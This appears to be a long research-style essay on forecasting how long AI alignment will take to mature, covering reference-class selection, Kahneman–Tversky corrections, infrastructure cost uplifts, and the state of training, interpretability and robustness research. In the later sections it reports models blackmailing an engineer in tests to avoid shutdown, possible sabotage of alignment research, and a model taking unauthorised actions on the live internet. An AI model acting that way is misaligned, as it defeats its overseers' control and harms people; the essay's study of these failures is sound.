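Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with alchemy in "Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?", a page that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alchemists in 1100 might have had half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, but none would have worked. Doctors who explained disease by four bodily fluids could not have cured rabies either. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI companies' plans for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, are in the same position.

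The argument that one of several plans will probably succeed is weaker if the plans all depend on the same missing theory. If six plans each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If they all need that theory, having six is little better than having one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the similarity by listing signs that the alignment field is immature. Researchers measure what a system does because they can't predict how its internal workings will change as it becomes more capable, and they hope AI systems will do the hard parts for them. The page illustrates the danger with OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* carried sensors to warn of hull damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a lasting change in strain. The company kept diving, and the hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people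 aboard.

These signs are evidence of where alignment stands today, but not of how long it will stay there. Yudkowsky and Soares give no number of years, so anyone who wants one has to supply the dates. Counting from the alchemists of 1100 to Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry textbook of 1789 gives 689 years, which would put mature alignment in 2690. Counting from 1661, when Robert Boyle published *The Sceptical Chymist*, gives 128 years and a date of 2129.

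Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The objection is right about timing. It is less fair to the claim that the field is immature, because people can check for signs of immaturity. The book's argument is weaker when it moves from immaturity to hopelessness. Louis Pasteur knew far more than medieval doctors did, but his theory was still badly incomplete when he successfully used a rabies vaccine in 1885, before anyone had identified a virus.

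Stuart Armstrong draws a more modest lesson from early medicine in *The Outside View isn't magic*. Doctors were educated, authoritative and useless for most of history, so people should not trust confident experts without some evidence that their claims tend to be true. This lesson assumes only that experts in the two fields are similar, and it can't be used to estimate a date.

A comparison can be useful without being a close match. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that many used the comparison to supply concepts, warn of policies that failed or make ambitious proposals thinkable. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. Aviation and alchemy are both useful as warnings too, and mislead only when someone uses them to estimate how long alignment will take.

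### Honest disagreement and motivated choice

People can disagree about reference classes in good faith because they start from different ideas of similarity, as *Multitudinous outside views* points out. Kahneman, for example, said in the interview quoted by Conversable Economist that there is no single answer to whether a new film should be compared with the director's earlier films or with others in the same genre.

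In an honest disagreement about which fields resemble alignment, each side gives reasons the other can test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes fields by how easily researchers can test a hypothesis. Researchers correct errors well in physics, where testing is easy, and less well in psychology, where it is hard. The paper places alignment nearer to psychology and warns that most alignment research could be wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell. A critic can challenge this comparison by checking whether fields with quick, decisive tests matured sooner, a pattern that molecular biology after 1953 fits.

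A commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* thought that when people choose a reference class to fit a conclusion, the conclusion comes from an inside view at best and wishful thinking at worst. Even when it comes from an inside view, if a forecaster expects alignment to take 50 years, picks cryptography because it took 52, and treats the match as confirmation, they have counted the same evidence twice.

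Four checks make this harder to do:

1. **Fix the milestone first.** The forecaster writes down what will count as maturity before looking up any dates. Someone who accepts AES as the finish for cryptography, but waits for unbreakable systems in computer security, has changed the test between fields.
2. **State the selection rule.** An example is "research fields since 1945 that defend against an intelligent adversary". Hatz gives her search terms and her reasons for excluding papers, so a reader can see that the review left out works that made no recommendations. That exclusion probably made the nuclear comparison look more useful.
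3. **List every field the rule admits.** The adversary rule admits cryptography and computer security, and also spam filtering, fraud detection and drug testing in sport. A forecaster who mentions only cryptography has to explain why.
4. **Include failures.** The list should contain fields that stalled or are still waiting, with the time they have waited so far.

The four fields in the table do badly on the second and third checks. People proposed them because each resembles alignment in some respect, and no single rule picks out all four.

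It also helps to apply the same rule to a different question. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Hanson treated past contacts between human societies as the obvious reference class for meeting aliens. A commenter asked why he didn't extend the trend towards more peaceful contact to aliens, when he seemed to extend it to AI systems in arguing that they would trade with people.

Some evidence suggests that building a wider class improves forecasts. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that a reference class did better than a few familiar analogies in private-equity investment decisions. In a second test, a method that combined a reference class with judgements of similarity predicted film revenues better than regression models did. But investors and film studios can learn from many finished cases, while the longest list of research fields that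 anyone has applied to alignment has ten entries.

The checks don't prove whether a forecaster chose fields in good faith. Someone who already knows how long the fields took can write a rule that passes the checks and still admits the convenient ones. A forecaster could reduce this risk by asking people who don't know the durations to judge which fields resemble alignment. A forecaster can also fail the checks without acting in bad faith, because a cryptographer will naturally think of cryptography first.

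### Whether anyone has measured it

No published study appears to have measured how often people in the alignment debate choose a reference class because of the answer it gives. In the closest work, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and much less over current facts or values.

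Their examples include two more reference classes. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, groups AI with earlier technological breakthroughs, which have always prompted countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which would mean waiting forever. Koçak and colleagues classify his comparison as a definition, and report that speakers overall left about 40% of their definitions unstated. That suggests people often treat such starting points as obvious. However, the researchers make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, so their results can't be used to tell motivated choices from honest ones.

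Researchers have come closer in studies of executive pay, where the data are better. Companies often justify a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a chosen group of peers. Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, found that firms appear to pick highly paid peers even after allowing for industry, size and other similarities. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, predicted which peers each firm would choose based on similarity alone. The peers that firms chose paid their chief executives 3.7% or 13.3% more than the predicted peers did, depending on the model.

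Albuquerque and colleagues then split this excess into a part associated with signs of the executive's talent, such as past results and press coverage, and a part associated with weak oversight by the board. The talent part had two to almost ten times as much effect on pay as the oversight part. So most of what looked like self-serving choice may reflect talent instead, though the result depends on how well those signs measure it.

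A similar study of alignment would need data on the fields many forecasters chose, their expectations before choosing, and independent ratings of how closely each field resembles alignment. Faulkender and Yang found that the bias towards highly paid peers was stronger in firms with smaller peer groups. If forecasters behave the same way, comparisons with a single field deserve the most suspicion.

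## How much to adjust for known differences

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster still knows ways in which alignment differs from the fields in it. For example, the number of people working on alignment is growing fast, and AI systems do part of the work. Ignoring these differences wastes information, but adjusting fully for them brings back the inside view and its optimism. Psychologists have a formula for how much to adjust, but it requires a number that nobody has measured for research fields.

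### The correction formula

The formula comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. It sets how far the forecaster should move an inside estimate, made from the details of the case, towards the class average:

forecast = class average + r × (inside estimate − class average).

Here r is the correlation between past inside estimates and the actual outcomes. It is 0 if the estimates did not help predict the outcomes and 1 if they predicted them perfectly.

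Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. If r is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. People tend to skip this correction. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of others usually predicts that its sales will be in the top 5%, as if first impressions predicted sales perfectly.

Now suppose an alignment researcher expects the field to reach dependable practice in 8 more years. One forecaster uses a class whose members needed 18 more years on average from the same stage, and another uses a class whose members needed 35. If r is 0.3, their forecasts are

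18 + 0.3 × (8 − 18) = 15 years

35 + 0.3 × (8 − 35) ≈ 27 years.

The correction narrows the gap between the forecasters from 17 years to 12. It always multiplies the gap by 1 − r, so it cannot settle a dispute over reference classes unless r is high.

Kahneman and Tversky estimate r as roughly 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs of cases in which an expert correctly predicts which case will have the larger outcome. An r of 0.3 therefore means ranking 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

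| r | Pairs ranked correctly | Forecast, class average 18 | Forecast, class average 35 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18 years | 35 years | 17 years |
| 0.3 | 65% | 15 years | 27 years | 12 years |
| 0.6 | 80% | 12 years | 19 years | 7 years |
| 0.9 | 95% | 9 years | 11 years | 2 years |

The same r determines how much the details should narrow the range of uncertainty. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for its class. If r is 0.3, it is 95% as wide. So if 90% of the fields in a class took between 5 and 60 years, a span of 55 years, the span for alignment would still be about 52 years.

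Some experts object that corrected forecasts almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. Someone who expects alignment to mature in three years may be right, but many people expect the same of their own fields, and most of them will be wrong.

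### Why the missing number matters

Nobody has measured r for how long research fields take to mature. That would require a set of fields with both the date each one matured and its members' earlier forecasts of how long that would take, and histories of science contain far fewer forecasts than dates.

Even a good study would leave r very uncertain, because there are so few fields. If a study of ten fields found a correlation of 0.3, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8. Estimating r to within 0.1 would take more than 300 fields. In the slower class, the forecast is 35 years if r is 0 and 14 years if r is 0.78, near the top of that interval. That 21-year difference comes from r alone, and it is larger than the 17-year difference between the two classes.

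When there are no past records, Kahneman and Tversky let the expert estimate r, for instance by asking whether the outcome is easier to predict than a football score and harder than the temperature in two days. They warn that experts will probably set r too high, because people overestimate in hindsight how predictable events were and remember the times when a strong first impression proved right. Kahneman and Tversky describe the whole procedure as a set of suggestions that nobody had systematically evaluated.

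The method may not suit questions like the one about alignment at all. Kahneman and Tversky's example of a problem with little or no relevant data on similar cases is predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. Experts on such problems can rely only on the details of the problem itself.

One of their suggestions, to change the quantity being compared, might help. Development projects in different technologies may have costs too different to compare, but the percentage by which each exceeded its budget depends on how realistic its planners were, and planners are much alike. A forecaster could similarly ask how many times longer past fields took than their members expected, and multiply the 8 years by that number.

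The forecaster still has to choose a reference class. If delays were similar to Flyvbjerg's average cost overruns for roads and rail, an estimate of 8 years would become 10 to 12. Kahneman's curriculum team expected to take about two years and took eight. The same ratio would turn 8 years into 32.

The ratio also corrects for shared optimism, which r does not detect. A correlation measures whether longer forecasts go with longer outcomes, so it can be perfect even if every forecast is too short. If every field took exactly twice as long as its members expected, r would be 1, and the formula would leave the 8-year estimate unchanged when the correct figure was 16. The formula therefore works only after the forecaster has removed any optimism that all the inside estimates share.

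### Testing the correction on infrastructure

Infrastructure planners have used reference classes more than anyone else. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) apply Kahneman and Tversky's formula to a railway that its planners expect to cost $4 billion, although similar railways cost $7 billion on average. With r at 0.6, the forecast becomes $5.2 billion. They too say that estimating r is more subjective without a record of past predictions.

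The British government uses a simpler method that needs no r. Since 2004, planners who want transport funding have had to add a percentage, called an uplift, to their cost estimate. The uplift depends on the type of project and on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi worked out the uplifts from completed projects, including 172 roads. Half of the roads overran by more than 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget must therefore add 32% for a new road, or 57% for a rail project.

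The first use was on Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Based on a class of 46 rail projects, the budget needed to be £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh opened a tram over much of the same route in 2014, at a cost of £776 million. This is only a loose check, because prices had risen and the plans had changed, but the uplift clearly moved the estimate in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

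The data behind the uplifts are good evidence that ordinary forecasts were too low. They don't test whether corrected forecasts were accurate, because none of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had reviewed used a reference class.

The British rules are also a useful model for handling differences. Planners may use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people behind the past projects did, and they should use a higher one if they have evidence that they are worse. The reviewers of the Edinburgh tram found little reason to reduce the uplift, since the promoters had not done the advanced risk analysis that might have justified it. Under the same rule, someone who wants to shorten alignment's forecast because AI systems now help with research would have to show that this help has already saved time on work similar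 to what remains.

Such a rule is sensible because people overrate how special their own case is. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. Part of this gap could arise because unusually hard projects look more unusual to the people running them. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) adds that two railways can differ in every physical detail and still be equally likely to overrun, and that a forecaster needs only this statistical similarity.

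That argument is strong for railways, where someone has checked it on real data, but much weaker for research fields. The ten fields in Snodin and Kinniment's sample took such different lengths of time that a new field could resemble any of them.

### Forecasting disputes and world events

Other researchers have compared forecasts made with and without past cases. In the test most relevant to predicting how long something will take, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 123 people to estimate when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they also described how those tasks related to the assignment, and they were about twice as likely to finish by the date they gave.

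Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, studied harder predictions. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and two countries close to fighting over a dam. The experts had to predict which of three to six listed decisions had followed. Some used only their judgement. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each one was, and stated which decision on the list its outcome matched. The researchers then used the match for the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

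Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and those using the structured method were right 46% of the time. Chance accuracy was 28%, according to a fuller working paper, Green and Armstrong (2004), *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, though two conflicts account for about three-quarters of the total gain. The researchers did not assign experts to the two groups at random.

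In 22 cases, experts predicted something other than what their own comparisons suggested, presumably because they thought the new conflict was different. They were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule applied to the same comparisons was right 45% of the time. The difference is only about four cases, but it fits Flyvbjerg's advice not to depart from the reference class without evidence.

Experts who could think of two or more similar conflicts also did better (56%) than those who thought of one (38%). This doesn't prove that looking for a second case helps, since people who can recall several may already know more. Experts who had worked on conflicts for at least five years did slightly worse than those with less experience.

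The best-controlled evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly gave some participants less than an hour of training. It covered comparison classes, averaging, statistical models and common biases. Participants then put probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The training reduced their error by about 6% to 11% in each of four years. (The measure of error was the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability and what happened.)

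In the final year of the study, trained forecasters reported which principles they had used, and those who reported using comparison classes were the most accurate. But forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, which may simply have been popular with good forecasters, or easier to find on some questions. In the first year, Chang and colleagues trained another group to build scenarios, without teaching it about comparison classes, and its accuracy improved just as much.

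These experiments support looking at past cases before forecasting. They are much less informative about alignment, because the questions resolved within months and many had close precedents. None of the experiments measured r for a forecast that takes decades to check.

### Close matches or a large sample

A forecaster can also remove dissimilar cases from the class, which leaves less to adjust for but makes the sample smaller. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, a publisher could compare a new book with all hardback novels or only with the author's earlier books, which are more similar to it but too few to show the full range of possible outcomes.

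Company accounts provide enough data to test such choices. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, used records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm, they built a class of past firms that were close to it on one measure, then checked how well the spread of sales growth in that class matched the growth that followed. Past operating profit margins were a particularly good measure to match on. Forecasters might not have guessed this, since they usually compare firms in the same industry.

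Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, extended the method to several measures at once. Combining them into a few summary measures improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon. Matching closely on more features can therefore help a great deal, provided there are thousands of cases to match. Theising also required every class to have at least 20 members. The ten-field sample is half that size, and the group of cryptography, computer security, molecular biology and bioethics has only four members.

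In a small sample, limiting the comparison to close matches helps only if it removes more error than the lost cases add. If times within a class have a standard deviation of σ years, the average of n fields will typically miss the true class average by σ/√n. The eight successful fields in the ten-field sample have a standard deviation of about 17 years. At that spread, the average of two fields is typically off by 12 years and the average of ten by about 5. Suppose someone compares alignment only with cryptography and computer security, because both face intelligent adversaries. Adding eight less similar fields would still make the average more accurate unless they pulled the true average away from alignment's by more than about 11 years.

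So a forecaster needs a strong reason to exclude fields. An adversary might well add more than 11 years, given how long computer security has taken, but two fields are too few to check this well.

### Giving several classes a share of the forecast

Conversable Economist quotes Kahneman's advice to consult several reference classes. A forecaster who has done so and still can't choose between them may weight each class and combine the results.

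Green and Armstrong have some evidence against this. When they pooled all 210 of their experts' comparisons, with or without weights for similarity, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%. Using only each expert's closest match worked better. But their experts were choosing one outcome from a short list, where a vote for the wrong option is useless. In a forecast of how many years something will take, the errors from a reference class that is too fast and one that is too slow partly cancel out.

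A single close match can also mislead. When US officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they compared it only with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

The most thorough use of weights in this area is in "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines", a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated how likely human-level AI would seem to someone who knew only when the field began, how much effort had gone into it, and that nobody had succeeded yet. In the simplest version, each year since 1956 counts as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson used several reference classes, including technologies that a serious scientific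 field was trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures, to estimate a chance of roughly 1 in 300 for the first year, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

Other versions counted attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Davidson gave each version a weight, then lowered the weights of those that had made success by 2021 look likely. The combined estimate was about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Given what AI systems can do in 2026, 8% looks too low. The method deliberately left out the details of AI research, which would have improved the estimate considerably.

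The updating step is useful for alignment whatever one thinks of that forecast. If a class starts with weight w, and a share S of its fields were still immature at alignment's present age, its new weight is proportional to w × S. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weights to a fast class, in which a quarter of fields were still immature at this age, and a slow class, in which three-quarters were. The updated weights are 25% for the fast class and 75% for the slow one. If the corrected forecasts are 15 years for the fast class and 27 for the slow one, the update raises the weighted average from 21 years to 24.

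A planner should also see the combined probabilities, because an average of 24 years doesn't show how much the two classes disagree. If the fast class gives a 60% chance that alignment matures within 15 years and the slow class gives 10%, the combined probability under the updated weights is 22.5%. A funder deciding whether to prepare for a short wait needs that figure more than the average.

The weights are still a matter of judgement, but a dispute over weights is narrower than a dispute over classes. Two people who each put 80% on opposite classes get about 17 and 25 years, a gap of about 7 years instead of 12.

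### Five differences and their directions

People who compare alignment with older fields most often mention these differences:

- Alignment's staff is growing by roughly a fifth every year, which should shorten the wait. Successful fields in the past grew too, so only growth beyond theirs counts, and it helps less if the work has to happen in sequence.
- Experiments are cheap, since a researcher can often repeat one on a new model within days. This shortens the wait compared with bioethics or computer security, but hardly at all compared with molecular biology after 1953, when experiments on phages were also quick.
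- AI systems already help with coding and mathematics, which shortens the wait by an amount nobody knows. The help is smaller where people must check the work carefully, and experiments have shown that misaligned models may sabotage alignment research.
- Developers will have few safe trials once systems are powerful enough for a failure to be catastrophic. This lengthens the wait, or could prevent the field from maturing at all, because engineers in most older fields learned from their worst accidents.
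- Alignment may have a deadline, since its methods have to work before such systems arrive. A deadline may attract money and people, but it mainly changes what the forecast is for, from the most likely date to the chance of finishing in time.

Three of these differences shorten the wait and one lengthens it, but we can't infer their combined effect from that count. A single catastrophe that researchers can't learn from could outweigh the benefit of years of cheap experiments.

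Guessing a size for each difference doesn't work well either. If a forecaster takes a fifth off the wait for each of the three favourable differences, the remaining wait is 0.8³, or about half, of the original. But this counts some of the benefit more than once, because the differences overlap. AI assistance is one reason experiments are cheap, and it has much the same effect as hiring more staff.

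### Counting the same difference twice

Roger Dearnaley estimated that alignment is about 10% done after some 10,000 person-years. A reader objected that a year of research achieves more in the 2020s than it did in the 1800s or 1900s, because results spread faster, tools are better, and small teams can run alignment experiments and quickly improve them. Dearnaley agreed but kept his estimate. It rested overwhelmingly on progress in the last five years or so, when researchers already had these advantages, so adjusting for them again would have counted them twice.

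The arithmetic supports Dearnaley. If modern researchers have done 10% of the work in 10,000 person-years, the other 90% will take 90,000 more at the same productivity. If someone halves that to 45,000 because modern researchers are twice as productive as their predecessors, and the workforce grows by 20% a year, the estimated wait falls from about 13 years to about 9, even though we have learned nothing new about alignment.

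Adjusting for modern productivity makes sense in a comparison with steam engines, because the 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work on their safety took place in the 18th and 19th centuries. If a person-year today is worth two from that period, a similar problem would now take 7,500 to 15,000 person-years. A figure based on recent alignment work doesn't need this adjustment, because it already reflects modern productivity.

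The same check applies to the correction formula. Suppose the researcher who expected alignment to take 8 more years had already allowed for AI assistance. With a class average of 18 years and r at 0.3, the formula gives 15 years. Taking a fifth off for AI assistance gives 12, but this also cuts the researcher's 8 years to 6.4, which counts the assistance twice in the researcher's estimate.

A forecaster could instead apply the one-fifth reduction only to the class average, because the older fields had no AI assistance. The average becomes 14.4 years and the forecast 12.5. This counts AI assistance only once, but in full, whereas the formula would have given the researcher's opinion of it a weight of 0.3. To justify the larger weight, the forecaster needs evidence that doesn't come from the researcher, such as measurements of how much faster alignment projects finish with AI help.

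## One field or several subfields maturing at different rates

AI assistance speeds up some kinds of alignment research more than others. AI agents can run many training experiments for a researcher, but they help less when nobody has worked out what to test. If the parts of alignment advance at different speeds, forecasters may need to give several dates instead of one.

### One date or several

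Alignment can be modeled as one field whose parts all mature on the same date, or as a bundle of subfields, each with its own maturity date and best historical match. In the bundle model, the date when alignment as a whole matures depends on how many of the subfields safety requires.

Suppose three subfields each have a 50% chance of maturing within 15 years, independently of the others. A forecaster who thinks safety needs all three should use the chance that all of them mature in time, which is 0.5³ = 12.5%. If the forecaster thinks any one would be enough, the right figure is the chance that at least one matures in time, which is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

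The gap is just as wide in years. If each subfield has the same chance of maturing in any given year, and a median wait of 15 years, then the chance that all three have matured after t years is

(1 − 2^(−t/15))³.

The chance that all the subfields have matured reaches 50% after about 34 years, whereas the chance that at least one has matured reaches 50% after five. Two people who agree about every subfield can therefore differ by about 29 years on when the field will mature, if one requires all the subfields to mature and the other requires only one.

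Subfields are unlikely to be fully independent. Let q be the probability that some common cause, such as a new way of training AI systems, makes all three mature in time or all three fail. Otherwise they are independent. The chance that all three mature is then 0.5q + 0.125(1 − q), and the chance that at least one does is 0.5q + 0.875(1 − q). If q is one half, these chances are 31% and 69%. If q is 1, both are 50%, and the three subfields behave like one field. The single-field and independent-subfields models are therefore two ends of a scale, and the useful question is how closely the subfields depend on each other.

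### How many people work on each part

McAleese gave each organisation in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* a single category. Adding up the full-time staff of the organisations still active in 2025 gives a rough size for each subfield.

| Category | Full-time staff | Largest employers |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind, Apart Research |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic, Goodfire |
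| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, METR |
| Language-model safety | 82 | OpenAI |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | A Cambridge research group |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs, Palisade Research |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 12 | Dovetail Research, Alignment Research Center |
| Everything else | 48 | Redwood Research |

The closest count for the subfield of training models to behave well is the 111 people in language-model safety and reinforcement-learning safety. McAleese has no separate category for adversarial robustness and put most of it under miscellaneous research.

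Giving each organisation a single label distorts the figures. All 40 people at Anthropic count towards interpretability, though the company also does a lot of work on training. Without them, interpretability would have 82 people instead of 122. But no plausible correction would close the gap of about ten to one between interpretability and theory. Theory has also shrunk, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten people working on it until that work ended in 2024. Interpretability has grown quickly, and 57 of its 122 staff work at organisations founded in 2024.

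### Training models to behave well

Developers can now remove many kinds of misbehaviour once they have found them. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to reduce ten categories of failure, such as violating people's privacy. For all ten, it found changes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable.

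A better score may not carry over to situations outside the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

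In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, so the AI itself faced no temptations. This dataset worked as well as the best of the lookalike scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on a broader audit. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes how it should behave. Leaving out that step raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%.

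Training on the lookalike scenarios could even do harm, because it raised the test score without improving results on separate audits as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues also found why an older method stopped being enough. Most of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats. That had worked while people mainly chatted with the models, but it left gaps once the models began using tools and acting on their own. Alignment results can therefore stop applying as models change, whereas molecular biologists' results about phages remained valid.

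These experiments used older small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since some training can generalise well while most does not. Lindsey's assessment deserves more weight in a forecast because it came seven months later and draws on experience with more capable models.

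Events outside the laboratory also support it. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its production models since Opus 4.5. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had reported three similar incidents in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on weak operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have used quite the same systems.

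This subfield is self-sustaining because companies need it to sell their products. It has no agreed standard of success. Anthropic can count failures, but it calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". At best, the subfield's methods are dependable only for ordinary conversations.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes internally. In late 2026 they were still arguing about which parts of the network to study.

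The obvious candidate is the neuron, which takes in numbers from earlier in the network and outputs one number, its activation. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could interpret the network. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to separate the mixed activations into cleaner "features".

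At the time, few neurons seemed interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field misread its evidence. For *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he retrained the old image network with modern design changes but the same size and data. This raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons seem to mix several jobs because what they detect expanded during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy"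 came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. Three studies in November 2026 give firmer measurements:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in another Qwen model. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. They accept that some neurons really do mix concepts.
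- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.
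- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, because the 92.2% came from only one. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the number it needs rises about twentyfold.

The last result matters most for timing, because a researcher explaining what a model did has to follow the active neurons, and larger models have more of them even if each one is easy to describe.

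*Media Monitor* (2026) reports two sceptical responses from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone can explain less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know the main function of nine neurons in ten and still be unable to explain how millions of them together produce a decision to deceive.

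The practical results are mixed too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped making complete understanding their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing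 out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it.

A forecaster could read this change of goals as a sign of maturity, since the methods are now useful enough to apply, or equally well as a sign that the original goal was too hard. Molecular biologists also changed their goals when they got stuck, and their field did very well. Either way, interpretability is self-sustaining but has no agreed standard of success, because its researchers disagree about the unit of explanation and so can hardly agree on what a finished explanation looks like.

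### Adversarial robustness

Research on adversarial robustness is the best evidence that plenty of effort and a clear target are not always enough for progress. In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Carlini showed a picture of a cat that a network labelled correctly. After a change too small to notice, the network was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole. Carlini said that in ten years researchers had written over nine thousand papers on the problem and made "very limited progress".

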